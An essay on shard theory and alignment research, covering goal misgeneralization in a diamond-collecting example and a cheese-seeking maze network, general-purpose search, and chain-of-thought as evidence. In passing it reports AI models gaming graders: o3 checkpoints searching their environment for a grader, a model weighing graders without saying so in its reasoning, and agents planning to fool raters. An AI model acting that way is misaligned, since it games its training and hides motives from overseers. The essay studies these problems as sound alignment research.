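Even when the same training events build a skill and a value, they may not build them equally well. For example, trainers might want an agent that collects diamonds, and give it 100 tasks, each in a different place, with a reward of 1 whenever it brings back a diamond. All 100 tasks require the agent to find its way around obstacles. In 90 of them, the diamond is shiny and there is nothing else to collect. The other 10 take place in jewellers' shops, where there is a dull diamond and a shiny bead, and the agent can carry only one.

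After training, the agent arrives at a beach, where again there is a dull diamond and a shiny bead.

| What the agent has learned | Reward over the 100 tasks | What it brings back from the beach |
|---|---|---|
| To want diamonds, but not to navigate | 0 | Nothing |
| To navigate, and to want shiny things | 90 | The bead |
| To navigate, and to want diamonds in shops and shiny things elsewhere | 100 | The bead |
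| To navigate, and to want diamonds everywhere | 100 | The diamond |

Learning to navigate earns the agent at least 90 points of reward, and learning to prefer diamonds in shops earns another 10. Learning to prefer diamonds everywhere earns nothing more, even if the agent repeats the same 100 tasks a million times. The agent could therefore get a perfect score in training and then, outside a shop, walk expertly around the rocks to pick up the bead instead of the diamond.

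Ten tasks might well have been enough if the trainers had put the dull diamonds and shiny beads in ten unrelated places, such as a cave, a ship and a forest. An agent that wanted shiny things everywhere else would then need a list of ten exceptions, while wanting diamonds everywhere would still take only one rule. So the variety of the tasks that distinguish a value from its rivals matters at least as much as their number.

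Pope thinks that neural networks favour the single rule. Training tends to find functions whose output changes little as the input changes, so "always be honest" should be easier to learn than "be honest unless this person won't notice". Filan objected that "always do what people rate highly" is also a single rule, and that "do what is good, even where the ratings are wrong" is the one with an exception. Pope agreed that training pushes a model towards whatever people rate highly. So a preference for simplicity helps in the diamond collector case, but it doesn't obviously favour honesty over flattery.

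The update rule doesn't favour skills over values. If all 100 tasks had separated diamonds from beads and only 10 had required swimming, the agent might have arrived at a lake wanting the right thing but unable to reach it. That failure would be much safer, but the worry is that real training looks more like the original example.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay written at Goodfire AI, argues that careless training can ruin a value while hardly affecting intelligence. Almost any task, even a badly designed one, rewards general intelligence. A model trained by mistake on the Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data will still gain knowledge, and a model that learns to deceive its supervisor may become cleverer by doing so. Training a value requires carefully designed signals, because only those distinguish what people want from things that resemble it.

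This seems right for values such as fairness or kindness, which most mathematics and programming problems never exercise. But nearly every task an AI assistant gets exercises the value of following instructions, so this value receives as much varied training as any skill, although it still competes with seeking the grader's approval.

The middle conclusion is ambiguous in the beach case, as it was with the key-collecting agents. The agent's behaviour could mean that its value for diamonds failed to generalize, or that a strange mixed value generalized perfectly. If "the trained value" means whatever best explains the agent's later behaviour, the middle conclusion can never be false. It is useful only if developers can identify the value before the agent reaches the beach, by testing the agent or looking inside the network.

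### Pope on new capabilities

Pope has another reason for optimism besides the four premises. *My Objections* lists many ways researchers have tried to get better performance out of computers, such as networks that edit their own parameters and language models that rewrite their own training data. Most of these don't work very well. Those that do, he writes, "typically integrate well" with existing alignment methods. One item on his list is itself an alignment method, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model rewrites texts it then trains on.

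Pope makes the claim more specific in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, where he pairs each of eight alignment techniques with each of eleven recent advances. He expects no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairs. One of the advances is RETRO, which lets a language model look things up in a store of text. Adding retrieval might force developers to retune their RLHF, but he regards this as ordinary engineering. He makes an exception for techniques that depend on a network's internal structure, since a new design may need new methods of inspection. He proposes testing his prediction by picking a technique and an advance at random and measuring whether the advance makes the technique less effective.

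One reader objected that Pope had changed the meaning of "capability advance". Yudkowsky uses it to mean that an AI becomes able to do new things, such as translating French, while Pope's list consists of changes to how engineers build and train AIs. The reader granted that the new abilities seen so far had not conflicted with alignment techniques, but argued that the sharp left turn is a prediction that a cluster of much larger ones will arrive at nearly the same time, and that these will conflict with those techniques. Another reader replied that Pope had meant the list to address a different worry, that AIs will speed up AI research.

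The reply is correct about what Pope was doing, but it means the list has little bearing on the middle conclusion. If developers apply RLHF again to a model with a new design, they have instilled the value a second time. That is good news about the technique, but it isn't evidence that a value, once learned, will direct abilities that appear later.

Pope's own informal tests are more relevant. He gave the same puzzles to a series of OpenAI models, from text-davinci-001 to GPT-4. In one puzzle, an AI is considering experimental brain surgery on someone and simulates how the person would react. The simulated patient says that he would never have agreed beforehand but is now delighted, and he urges the AI to operate on the real him at once. The two earliest models were persuaded. The next, text-davinci-003, suggested consulting experts, and GPT-4 identified the sudden change in preferences as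 a reason for alarm.

In another puzzle, pressing a button would make the AI hate humans. Pope gave the models the argument that if you hate humans, pressing the button is a good idea, so you should press it. Text-davinci-003 refused but couldn't explain what was wrong with the argument, while GPT-4 could. The refusal appeared one model before the reasoning that justified it, the reverse of the order the sharp left turn would suggest.

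Pope doubts that OpenAI trained its models on questions like these, so the improvement looks like generalization. But the models differed in their training as well as their ability, and a good answer to a puzzle may show understanding but not motivation. The models were also weak by current standards.

Pope also doubts that skills generalize as far as the pessimists suppose. Learning to edit genes with CRISPR did not teach people how to build molecular machines. He argues that an AI will need data from each new domain, and that the same data will help people judge its plans. They could, for example, check which past experiments a model consulted. If he is right, AIs will gain new skills gradually, and people will have opportunities to train the values that go with them.

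Filan answered that learning from data is a general skill, and that some people are better at it than others. Pope agreed that AIs will eventually learn from data better than people do, but insisted that they will still need the data. Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, points out that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. So in at least some fields, a skill can improve a lot without new data for a supervisor to examine.

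### Values that stay silent

Shard theory holds that values depend on context, which creates a problem for the middle conclusion. Pope counts it as a success for this view that the "values" of language models depend heavily on the prompt, and he predicts that useful AI systems will not pursue the same thing in every context. But a new context may then fail to activate a value, and the agent would keep its skill without the value that used to direct it.

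This can be a good thing. An agent that learned to cheat in a badly designed programming exercise may never cheat anywhere else, because nothing else resembles the exercise. But the same limits apply to its good habits.

Extending the diamond arithmetic slightly shows how much the range of training contexts matters. Suppose an agent can notice both "diamond" and "diamond in a cave", and it trains only in caves. Both features are present at every reward, so they receive identical updates, and each contributes half of the agent's attraction to diamonds. On a beach, only the "diamond" feature is present, so the attraction is half as strong.

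Now suppose the trainers divide the training evenly among k kinds of place. The general feature receives every update, while each local feature receives only the updates from its own kind of place. The share of the pull that survives in a new place is

k / (k + 1)

In a new kind of place, the diamond value keeps 50% of its full pull if the agent trained in one kind of place, and 90% if it trained in nine. Suppose the agent also has a rival value that is active everywhere, with 60% of the diamond value's full pull. In the caves, the diamond value is stronger. On the beach, the rival is stronger if the agent trained only in caves, but the diamond value is stronger if it trained in nine kinds of place. The agent's behaviour can therefore reverse in a new context even though its values have not changed since training.

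One participant in a discussion of the LessWrong forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* suspected that something like this happens to language models. If developers use only a few similar examples of ethical behaviour in complex situations, a model may classify them all as training or tests. The participant thought more varied examples should help but wasn't sure how much.

The arithmetic suggests a reason for doubt if the agent can also detect "diamond during training". This feature is present at every reward, wherever the training takes place, so it receives the same updates as "diamond". The share that survives in a new place outside training then falls to k / (2k + 1), which is 47% for nine kinds of place and stays below half however many the trainers add. Variety helps with contexts that the trainers can vary, but not with a feature that all training shares and the agent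 can detect.

Trainers can't include examples of situations that don't exist yet. Byrnes asks whether an AI's motivation to be obedient or helpful would survive the changes that the AI itself brings about as it invents technologies and thinks of options that nobody had considered.

People sometimes apply a value in contexts where it would normally have no influence. Pope remarked on AXRP that philosophical reflection rarely affects what people choose to eat, and Filan replied that he was a vegan. Filan avoids meat because of an abstract conviction, not because he dislikes the taste. Pope considered this unusual, and suggested that people learn to prefer consistency among their beliefs, which can lead them to apply a principle in new areas.

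A value can also influence which other values become active. Someone who wants to stay fit may hide the Oreos, knowing that seeing them would trigger a desire to eat them. This makes sense for a person whose values depend on context and who can predict the next context but, as Pope points out, not for someone who gives fitness and Oreos fixed weights in every situation. An agent that could do the same might keep a value from becoming inactive in a new situation, but it would have to anticipate that situation.

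## Where planning fits

Someone who hides the Oreos from herself is making a plan. Planning lets an agent do things that no past reward taught it to do, so it matters a lot for whether values and skills generalize together. If the agent's values themselves produce its plans, then better planning should extend those values too. But if the planner works equally well for any goal, an agent could get much better at planning without becoming more likely to plan for what its developers intended.

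### How shards come to make plans

In the main essay of *Shard Theory*, Pope and Turner argue that a baby gets most of what it needs to plan by learning to predict what it will sense, before it has made any plans, because planning requires knowing what an action would lead to before taking it.

Reinforcement then adds small planning routines. One might be "if this movement would bring the juice into view, make it". This is much like a reflex, except that a prediction triggers it instead of something the child sees. As the child acquires more routines, it can string them together and imagine several steps ahead.

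By this point the baby has many shards, and they often favour different things. A baby that turned towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back towards the juice would get neither, so training should penalize this and favour settling on one plan. Pope and Turner call the process that selects the plan *bidding*. The juice shard bids for a plan by activating in ways that previously made juice plans more likely to go ahead. In Chan's example, the juice shard brings back memories of drinking juice. If those memories have led to juice in the past, reinforcement will strengthen the shard's tendency to bring them up at the right moments.

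In Pope and Turner's account, most shards do no planning themselves, although the word "bid" makes them sound like agents with their own plans. Turner guesses that even the most sophisticated shards share a single world model.

Suppose a thirsty child thinks of three plans, and her planner adds up the bids for each. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Juice shard's bid | Friend shard's bid | Total |
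|---|---|---|---|
| Drink juice alone in the kitchen | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Play with a friend in the garden | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Take juice to the garden and share it | 8 | 6 | 14 |

She shares the juice. Now suppose she has just drunk two glasses of water, and the juice shard's bids fall to a quarter of their strength. The totals become 3, 10 and 8, so she goes out to play and leaves the juice behind. Her shards are the same, but her circumstances activate them differently.

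Adding the bids was an arbitrary choice, because shard theory doesn't specify how the planner combines them. Chan pointed out that it also doesn't specify what form the bids take, how much weight each shard has, or how the planner works. A different rule for combining bids could change the decision. Lampreys seem to use a rule in which separate brain regions bid for actions such as fleeing or tracking prey, and the strongest single bid wins. Under that rule, the thirsty child would drink her juice alone, since 12 is the largest number in the table.

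An AI could have a strong shard for finishing its task and several weaker ones for honesty, caution and respect for its users. If the planner adds up the shards' bids for each plan, the weaker shards can together outweigh the strong one. If the strongest single bid wins, the weaker shards may never affect the outcome. So to predict what an agent will do, we would need to know how its planner combines bids as well as which shards it has.

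### Steering the search

Turner (2022), in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, argues that values steer an agent's search for plans and are not what the search optimizes against. In his example, a mother wants her son to take school seriously. She could raise a boy who cares about working hard, or one who cares about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. The second boy has a reason to look for plans that fool her. To keep him working as he gets cleverer, she would have to correctly judge every plan he could think of.

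Even an honest search has a milder version of this problem, called the *optimizer's curse*. If you rate many plans and choose the highest-rated one, you will tend to choose one you have overrated. Suppose all the plans are equally good and your ratings contain random errors with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the winner among 10 plans will be overrated by about 1.5 points, the winner among 1,000 by 3.2, and the winner among a million by 4.9.

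Those errors are fairly small because they are random. Deliberately searching for a plan that deceives whoever rates it could produce a much larger error. Turner argues that an agent that wants diamonds has no reason to search for plans that fool its own judgement, because it can predict that doing so would lead to fewer diamonds. It may still overrate a plan by accident.

Turner infers that values don't have to be perfect to work. He describes a person's liking for candy as a few thousand subshards, one of which makes the person salivate when they hear the word "candy" while hungry. Without that subshard, they would still like candy. But he concedes that other changes to a shard could abruptly change what an agent does, and he regards these as a major source of danger.

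Shah doubted that the distinction between the two boys was clear enough to show which kind of AI is safer. Turner had sketched a planning program that starts with an empty plan, generates five changes to it, and keeps the first one that raises the diamond shard's evaluation. Shah observed that this program searches for plans that the diamond shard will rate highly, which is supposedly what the bad design does. Turner admitted that he lacked a precise definition, but replied that the two designs differ in which plans they generate. A vegan activist and a businessman not only judge plans differently but have also spent years collecting different information and learning to think of different plans. Similarly, an agent rewarded in training for making diamonds will generate better ways to make them, while one rewarded for high ratings will generate plans to study the rater.

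This is a plausible reply, but Shah seems to be right that it makes safety depend on the history of rewards. The o3 checkpoints that searched their environment for a grader may be examples of what happens when that history goes badly.

Byrnes objected that the original problem was still there "off-stage". The AI ends up wanting diamonds as it understands them, which may not be what the programmer meant. It may therefore see a plan as a brilliant way to make diamonds when she would say the plan exploits a loophole. After talking to Byrnes, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. Turner has given a good reason to expect agents not to trick their own values, but that reason applies equally to agents with the wrong values.

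### One search for every goal

Turner writes that values optimize the world by using the rest of the agent's mind, including "the general-purpose planning API". An API is a standard way for one piece of software to request something from another. In his candy example, when the agent is hungry and candy is available, one subshard uses the planning API to make getting candy a subgoal. The API would presumably work equally well for getting flowers or money.

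This is a problem for the argument that skills and values generalize together. If the planner can serve any shard, improving it helps whichever shard controls it. An AI with a weak shard for honesty and a strong one for pleasing its grader would become better at pleasing its grader.

Better planning can also shift the balance between values without changing how strong they are. Suppose the thirsty child learns to order things by phone and thinks of having a crate of juice delivered to her room. The juice shard bids 20 for this plan and the friend shard bids nothing, so the plan beats sharing, which still has a total of 14. Her new skill created a better option for the juice shard than for the friend shard. An AI's new abilities might likewise create far more ways to finish tasks than ways to be considerate.

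Thane Ruthenis, another alignment researcher, argues for a particularly clear separation between planning and values. *Value Formation* (Ruthenis, 2022) describes an agent's world model as a web of connected facts and its *general-purpose search* as a single algorithm. The algorithm takes the world model and a description of how some of those facts should be, and returns the actions most likely to make them so. The world model, which contains the agent's knowledge of things like chess, banks or spiders, is enormously complicated, while the search algorithm is comparatively simple and roughly the same for every goal.

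Ruthenis expects training to put this search under the control of the agent's habits at first, rather than aim it straight at reward. By the time the search develops, the agent has many useful habits that it can't put into words, and a search aimed straight at reward would ignore the knowledge in them. The habits can set the search's problem, as when pain makes you think only about stopping the pain. They can also rule out some plans, as fear does, or override the search's conclusion, as when you jump back from a snake. But he expects the search to work out what the habits are for, represent this as explicit goals, and eventually take control.

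One of his examples, from the discussion of Turner's essay, concerns the boy who cares about working hard. Suppose a pandemic closes his school, and he goes to live on a tropical island with a grandmother who bakes cakes and never disciplines him. His classroom habits are useless there. But if he knows he values hard work, he can make it an explicit goal, predict that the cakes and the sea will distract him, and plan around them. An explicit goal could therefore let a value guide behavior in situations that would not activate the original shard.

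In another example, a man who dislikes spiders bets that he can sleep in a haunted house. He doesn't think of spiders, so his aversion doesn't influence him until he wakes with one on his nose. If he had made "no spiders" an explicit rule of planning, he would have checked for them.

A commenter who defended shard theory replied that checking isn't enough. The man could check, conclude that the house is full of spiders, and carry on packing, unless something in him still objected to spiders. Likewise, some existing influence has to make the boy on the island adopt hard work as a goal and keep it in mind. The commenter also denied that there is a separate planner. A language model writes a long text by producing one word, adding it to what it has read so far, and producing the next. On this view, planning is a similar loop, in which each thought activates the shards that produce the next.

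Turner took a less radical position in his reply to Ruthenis. He thought general-purpose search probably comes from heuristics that control the search machinery. Several habits might each depend on whether the agent can reach the other side of a room, and training should favour computing this once and sharing the answer over computing it separately for each habit. A general planner could develop from such shared parts, and the shards would control it from the start, so he didn't see why they would lose control of it later. Ruthenis largely accepted this account of the origin, but thought the search would take over wherever it came from.

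Turner's account explains well why a planner would begin by serving shards, but it gives less reason to think the planner would depend on any particular shard. A routine for judging distances, for example, has to work for every shard that uses it, so the more shards share it, the less it can be specialized for one of them. The process Turner describes would therefore tend to produce a goal-neutral planner. The commenter avoids this conclusion, but has to explain how people can plan so competently for goals they have just acquired.

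### Retargeting the search

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, proposed in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) that developers could make use of a goal-neutral planner. They would look inside a trained network, find the search process, and change its goal directly, which he called *retargeting the search*. This requires a search process that can take different goals and a network whose concepts resemble ours. The developers would find the network's own concept of, say, what the user intends, and connect the search to it.

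If this method worked, developers would not have to worry that training had produced a different goal from the one they wanted. They would still have to choose a good goal, and Wentworth didn't think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slight mistake in the target could be fatal. He added that a system with no search of this kind might not be very dangerous.

Wentworth's evidence that minds can contain such a search was a list of things an acquaintance had done at work over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad in time for Christmas, and making April Fools' jokes for a website. Evolution didn't prepare anyone for this combination of tasks. The example also shows why retargeting would be delicate. Finding housing involves many smaller searches, such as finding out who has a spare room. Developers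 would want to replace only the outermost goal and leave the smaller searches free to change.

Shah objected that most of a planner's skill may lie in which plans it considers. A system that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and some process has to suggest those plans first. If developers change only how the system chooses among plans, it will choose the best plan for the new goal from those suggested for the old one.

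The chess program Stockfish illustrates the problem. It combines search with highly specialized ways of evaluating whether a position is likely to lead to a win. Another commenter imagined changing its goal to having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. Those evaluations would then be of little use, and the program would probably have to recompute its tables of endgame results from scratch.

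Wentworth answered that a system can often work out new shortcuts by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the distance to the exit is the length of a straight line. That distance roughly indicates which paths to try first, and the method works equally well wherever you put the exit. *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), his follow-up essay, develops the idea into a search that sketches a rough solution, treats the parts of the sketch as smaller problems, and repeats.

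The maze and the chess program seem to be good examples of different things. The maze shortcut is knowledge about the environment, which is useful for any goal, while the endgame tables are knowledge about winning. Shah eventually accepted that Wentworth's design was plausible, though he still expected real systems to be much more specialized. Another participant replied that very specialized systems aren't the ones people worry about, because a system that can cope with unfamiliar tasks must have general methods. That is a fair point, but people have general methods too, and most are still far better at their own jobs than at other people's.

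The dispute is hard to settle by inspecting networks. *Searching for Search*, an essay on finding search processes inside neural networks, observes that there are clear examples of search but no good account of what they have in common. If researchers found nothing in a network like the search in a chess program, they wouldn't know whether the network had no general search or an unfamiliar kind.

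### Three kinds of planner

An AI that buys supplies for a hospital might first be trained to get patients what they need, then become a much better planner through training on thousands of unrelated logistics problems. Whether its concern for patients also shapes these better plans depends on how its planner is built.

The planner's goal might be replaceable, as Ruthenis and Wentworth suppose. Better planning would then make the AI much better at helping patients, as long as that remained its goal. But if a malicious instruction or a competing shard replaced that goal with a supplier's profit, the AI would pursue profit just as skilfully. Better planning would neither strengthen nor weaken the original value, so whether the AI kept helping patients would depend on what set the planner's goal.

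Or the planner might consist entirely of routines that are inseparable from values, as the commenter's view suggests. The AI's knowledge of how to get insulin to a ward by Tuesday would be inseparable from its tendency to do so. If its concern for patients were replaced with a concern for profit, it would become incompetent. Values would generalize with skills most reliably in this design, because the skills couldn't work without them. But the logistics training wouldn't help the hospital much, because what the AI learned there would be tied to what it came to value there.

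A mixture of general and goal-specific planning skills seems more likely than either alone. Estimating delivery times and breaking a task into steps are useful for almost any goal, while knowing which nurse to call about a shortage is useful mainly for helping patients. An AI with this mixture would pursue profit clumsily at first, relying on its general routines, and improve as it learned. It would start out better at helping patients than at pursuing any rival goal, but that advantage would shrink as more of its skill came from general routines.

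One could measure how separable an agent's values and skills are by changing its goal and comparing its performance with that of an agent trained on the new goal from the start. The two should perform almost equally well if the goal can be replaced, but the changed agent should perform very poorly if its routines are tied to its old values. Turner and others have partly redirected a small maze-solving network, but the most useful result would be a trend across model sizes. If larger systems lose less skill when their goals change, then values and skills become easier to separate as systems become more powerful.

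Today's language models look much like the first design, at least from the outside. The same model will plan a campaign for a vegan charity and then one for a butcher, about equally well. But it also has values beyond the goal a user gives it, which make it follow the user's instructions and refuse to help with poisoning someone. Developers probably most need to preserve the values that determine which goals the planner accepts. These values can lag behind the model's planning ability, for example if it learns to design a new poison before it learns to recognize a disguised request for one.

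### Ngo's complaint

Richard Ngo, who led the paper that distinguishes capability from goal misgeneralization, complained that shard theory is neither a theory nor a hypothesis. He thought it mostly restated what sceptics of deep learning already assume, that neural networks are collections of heuristics. He wanted it to answer the question "how do rational agents emerge from collections of shards?"

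Pope and Turner had compared most shards to bacteria or thermostats in how much they optimize. Ngo thought talking about shards was valuable because they could cover the whole range from a thermostat to an agent with long-term plans, with simpler parts combining into more goal-directed ones. He believed shard theorists neglected this because they were so determined to reject the idea of an agent maximizing a single quantity.

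Another reader put the objection more sharply. Early in the theory's account, shards are rules such as "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it", but later they have beliefs and desires and negotiate with one another. It was already unclear how a crude collection of habits turns into a rational agent, and the theory seems to raise the same question again about the shards inside the agent.

Turner replied that he hadn't ignored the question and had once written about it in some detail. He had earlier agreed that there was "a substantial gap". He said he hadn't filled it because he burned out before getting past the introductory material, and decided to look for experimental results instead. He attributed the burnout partly to people who didn't seem to understand the theory but kept telling him that everyone already knew it.

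He also rejected the comparison with the sceptics. They expect a collection of shallow statistical tricks, whereas he expects heuristics that interlock and gradually build up intelligence. This difference answers the charge that shard theory adds nothing new, but it doesn't answer Ngo's main question, because it doesn't explain how the heuristics interlock. The example of the child's juice routines makes it plausible that planning can grow out of reflexes, but it doesn't show whether the resulting planner will have a replaceable goal.

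### Plans that a model writes down

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, a practice called *chain of thought*. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) lists it as a search method, alongside others such as generating many answers and keeping the best. Chain of thought makes the commenter's comparison with language models almost literal, because a model can generate a plan, identify a problem and generate another plan, all by adding words to a text that it then reads.

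This doesn't rule out a separate planner. The network might contain a general search and use the text to record intermediate steps, or it might have only specialized routines that the text links together. Either could produce the same text. Asking a model to plan for a goal it was trained to avoid wouldn't settle which is true either, because a poor plan might result from the trained avoidance rather than an inability to plan.

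The text is still useful evidence because it often contains plans that the model considered and rejected, along with its stated reasons, whereas in the child's case we had to invent the bids. For example, a model may write that one approach would be faster but that the user asked it not to edit a certain file, which looks like two influences competing over a plan.

But the stated reasons may not be the real ones. Claude Fable 5, for instance, could take graders into account without writing about them, so finding no bad motive in the text is weak evidence that the model has none.

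A model's written reasoning is probably better evidence about its skills than about its values. To work out a thirty-step plan, a model may have to write down much of its work. Preferring one finished plan to another may take only a single step, which the model can perform without writing it down.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reason influenced its decision by changing the reason and letting the model continue from the edited text. For example, if a model writes that it rejected a plan because the user would object, they can delete that sentence. If the model then accepts the plan, the sentence probably influenced the decision. If it still rejects the plan, the result is harder to interpret, because the decision may have had another cause all along, or the model may have generated the same reason again.

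## The maze-solving network with several goals

Editing a model's written reasoning can change only what the model wrote down, but in a small network researchers can change the numbers inside the network itself. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), using a network that controls a simulated mouse looking for cheese. Turner proposed and supervised the project as a first test of shard theory.

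Langosco and colleagues had already trained the network for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It controls a mouse that starts at the bottom left of a maze of up to 25 by 25 squares. The network receives an image of the whole maze and gets a reward of 10 when the mouse reaches the cheese. During training the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block at the top right, and after 200 million steps the mouse reached it almost every time.

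Mini and colleagues then observed the mouse in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. In some mazes it went to the cheese, in others it navigated skilfully past the cheese towards the top-right corner, and in a few it went to neither.

The training explains why both tendencies might form. The cheese was always on one of 25 squares in the top right, so heading there was a good start, but the mouse also needed a tendency to go to nearby cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained another network with the cheese always in the top-right corner square, and that network learned just to go to the corner.

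### When the mouse goes for the cheese

The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. In many mazes the routes to the cheese and to the corner start out the same and then split at what Mini and colleagues called the *decision square*. They ran the mouse in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region. The mouse got the cheese in 71.4% of these.

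They then used logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements, to find out what the choice depended on. Three measurements predicted it with 82.4% accuracy. The mouse was more likely to get the cheese if

- the cheese was close to the top-right corner,
- the cheese was few steps from the decision square, and
- the cheese was close to the decision square in a straight line, ignoring walls.

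The cheese's closeness to the corner mattered most. In one maze the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it didn't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

When the cheese was far from the corner, the mouse could still find its way around, but the cheese had less influence on where it went. The mouse's skill therefore generalized better than its attraction to cheese did. Shard theory would predict this weaker attraction. Nearly every rewarded move towards cheese had been towards cheese that was both nearby and near the corner, so a cheese shard should be most active in situations like that.

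The straight-line distance is the most interesting of the three, because an agent that only wanted its reward soon would count steps and ignore the distance through walls. Turner had used shard theory to predict this effect before the project began, but it has the weakest support. Peli Grietzer, who did the statistics, found that leaving it out lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%, and that in a second batch of 10,000 runs leaving it out made no difference. Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis on 13 networks whose training regions varied in size. The other two measurements had the expected effect in all 13 networks, but straight-line distance had it in only nine.

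Grietzer also described a rival explanation without separate shards. In this explanation, the mouse gains a little value on every turn from being near the corner, and a fixed amount from reaching the cheese. It prefers value sooner and doesn't know that the cheese ends the episode. Those fixed preferences might produce both of the stronger effects. Grietzer doubted that they would fit the data in detail, but hadn't checked. So the statistics show that the mouse's choices depend on context in a fairly predictable way, but don't show whether two separate influences are competing inside it.

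### Moving the goal

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing an input. About halfway through, the mouse's network computes 128 grids of activations, called channels, each 16 by 16. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around the maze and found 11 channels in which the high values followed it.

To test what the 11 channels did, the researchers ran the network on a second maze and copied those channels' activations into its processing of the first. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour largely through the position of the cheese.

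The researchers then chose a spot in the maze and set the corresponding activation in one channel to a high value. They changed only one of the 32,768 activations at that stage and did no retraining, but the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the chosen spot.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct route. In 13-by-13 mazes the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These scores describe single moves rather than whole routes. A mouse that made each correct move with probability 0.695 would complete a ten-step route without a mistake only about 3% of the time, though it might still arrive after wandering. Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit did,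 so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

The edits also worked better the closer the target square was to the route from the mouse's starting point to the top-right corner. Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first reported the work in a forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. When a reader of the post asked about the largest mazes, one of the team guessed that they could send the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14%. The mouse's remaining tendency to head for the top-right corner probably explains much of this, since it also tends to ignore real cheese that is far from that corner.

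A different edit weakened the attraction to cheese. The team recorded the network's activations with the mouse at its starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without, and subtracted the difference from the activations at every later step. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the top right. A similar edit strengthened its attraction to the corner, and the two edits could be combined without interfering with each other. This is better evidence for several goals than the statistics are, because the researchers could adjust one attraction without destroying the other. However, adding the cheese difference didn't strengthen the attraction to cheese, and subtracting the corner difference didn't weaken the attraction to the corner.

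### Whether the edits changed what the mouse wants

A commenter on the forum post objected that the channels might only represent where the cheese is. Editing them would then change the network's information about the cheese's location, not its goals. The subtraction results fit this reading, because the edited mouse often behaved exactly as it did when there was no cheese in the maze.

Turner replied that any motivation must eventually break down into simple computations that don't look like motivations. In his view, changing the network's stored location for the cheese is part of changing its cheese-seeking. Another reply was that different cheese channels seem to trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, so they do more than store a location.

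Turner is probably right about motivation in general, but the objection matters a great deal for whether values and skills can be separated. Any competent cheese-seeker will go where it perceives cheese, even if its desire for cheese is thoroughly mixed up with its ability to navigate. Moving the perceived cheese shows that the navigation works for many destinations, but not that you could replace the desire for cheese with another desire and keep the navigation.

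Before publishing their results, Turner, Mini and Grietzer invited readers of *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023) to estimate the chance that the network's shards were "roughly disjoint" from its maze-solving ability. One reader put it at 25%, and another at about 12%, provided that the edit did something less trivial than change where the mouse perceives the cheese. By the second reader's standard, the question is still open. The edit that strengthens the corner's pull comes closer to changing a desire, but the team made it by comparing a maze with one whose top-right square was higher up, so it too may have changed a perception.

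Follow-up work on the same network suggests that the error arises after the network has located the cheese. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer represent a direction to move in. If the cheese is in the training region, they point towards it. If it is elsewhere, they often point towards the top right, even though earlier channels have located the cheese correctly. *Exploring shard like behavior* (2024) similarly found that every layer encodes the presence of cheese, but that the cheese affects the mouse's behaviour only in part of the maze.

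These results count against the idea that a value generalizes as far as the concept it depends on. The mouse's network represented the cheese well when it was in unfamiliar places, but often didn't act on that representation. Similarly, Pope's language model represented logical relations but judged sentences by the words they shared.

### Several targets

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarizes a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town that extended the experiment to a game with more goals. The agent has to collect a blue key, a green key and a red key, in that order, to open the locks on the way to a gem. When the researcher removed the locks and put each object in its own arm of a cross-shaped maze, the agent still went for the blue key first 93% of the time. It could have gone straight to the gem, so it kept a habit that had been useful in training but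 was no longer needed.

In this network, the same channels responded to all four objects at different strengths, and no object had its own channels. Adding one constant to every activation in a layer was enough to switch the agent's target. With an offset of +4.8, the agent went for the green key 94% of the time, and with -5.8 it went for the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still navigate in both cases.

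Here the objects stayed where they were and the agent chose a different one, which looks more like a change of goal than moving the perceived cheese does. But activations in this network normally rise as the agent collects keys, so a positive offset may have worked by making the network respond as if the blue key were already gone, which would again be a false belief. The thesis also shows that separate goals needn't occupy separate parts of a network, so researchers looking for a shard as a distinct component may not find one.

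Brown and Young used a different method and also found that one agent can be drawn to several goals. They trained maze agents to reach one object and then to reach another, and the agents usually remained somewhat attracted to the features of the first object. A simple model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. Shard theorists hope to predict an agent's values from its history of rewards, and this result is a small success toward that goal, although Brown and Young ran each training sequence only once.

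### Whether a stronger agent would look like this

The mouse's network is small, with 3.5 million parameters. It learned a single task, has no memory, and chooses each move from one picture without explicit planning. Studying it therefore can't settle the dispute over general-purpose search. Other networks may provide better evidence. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), for example, describes planning inside a network with memory that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

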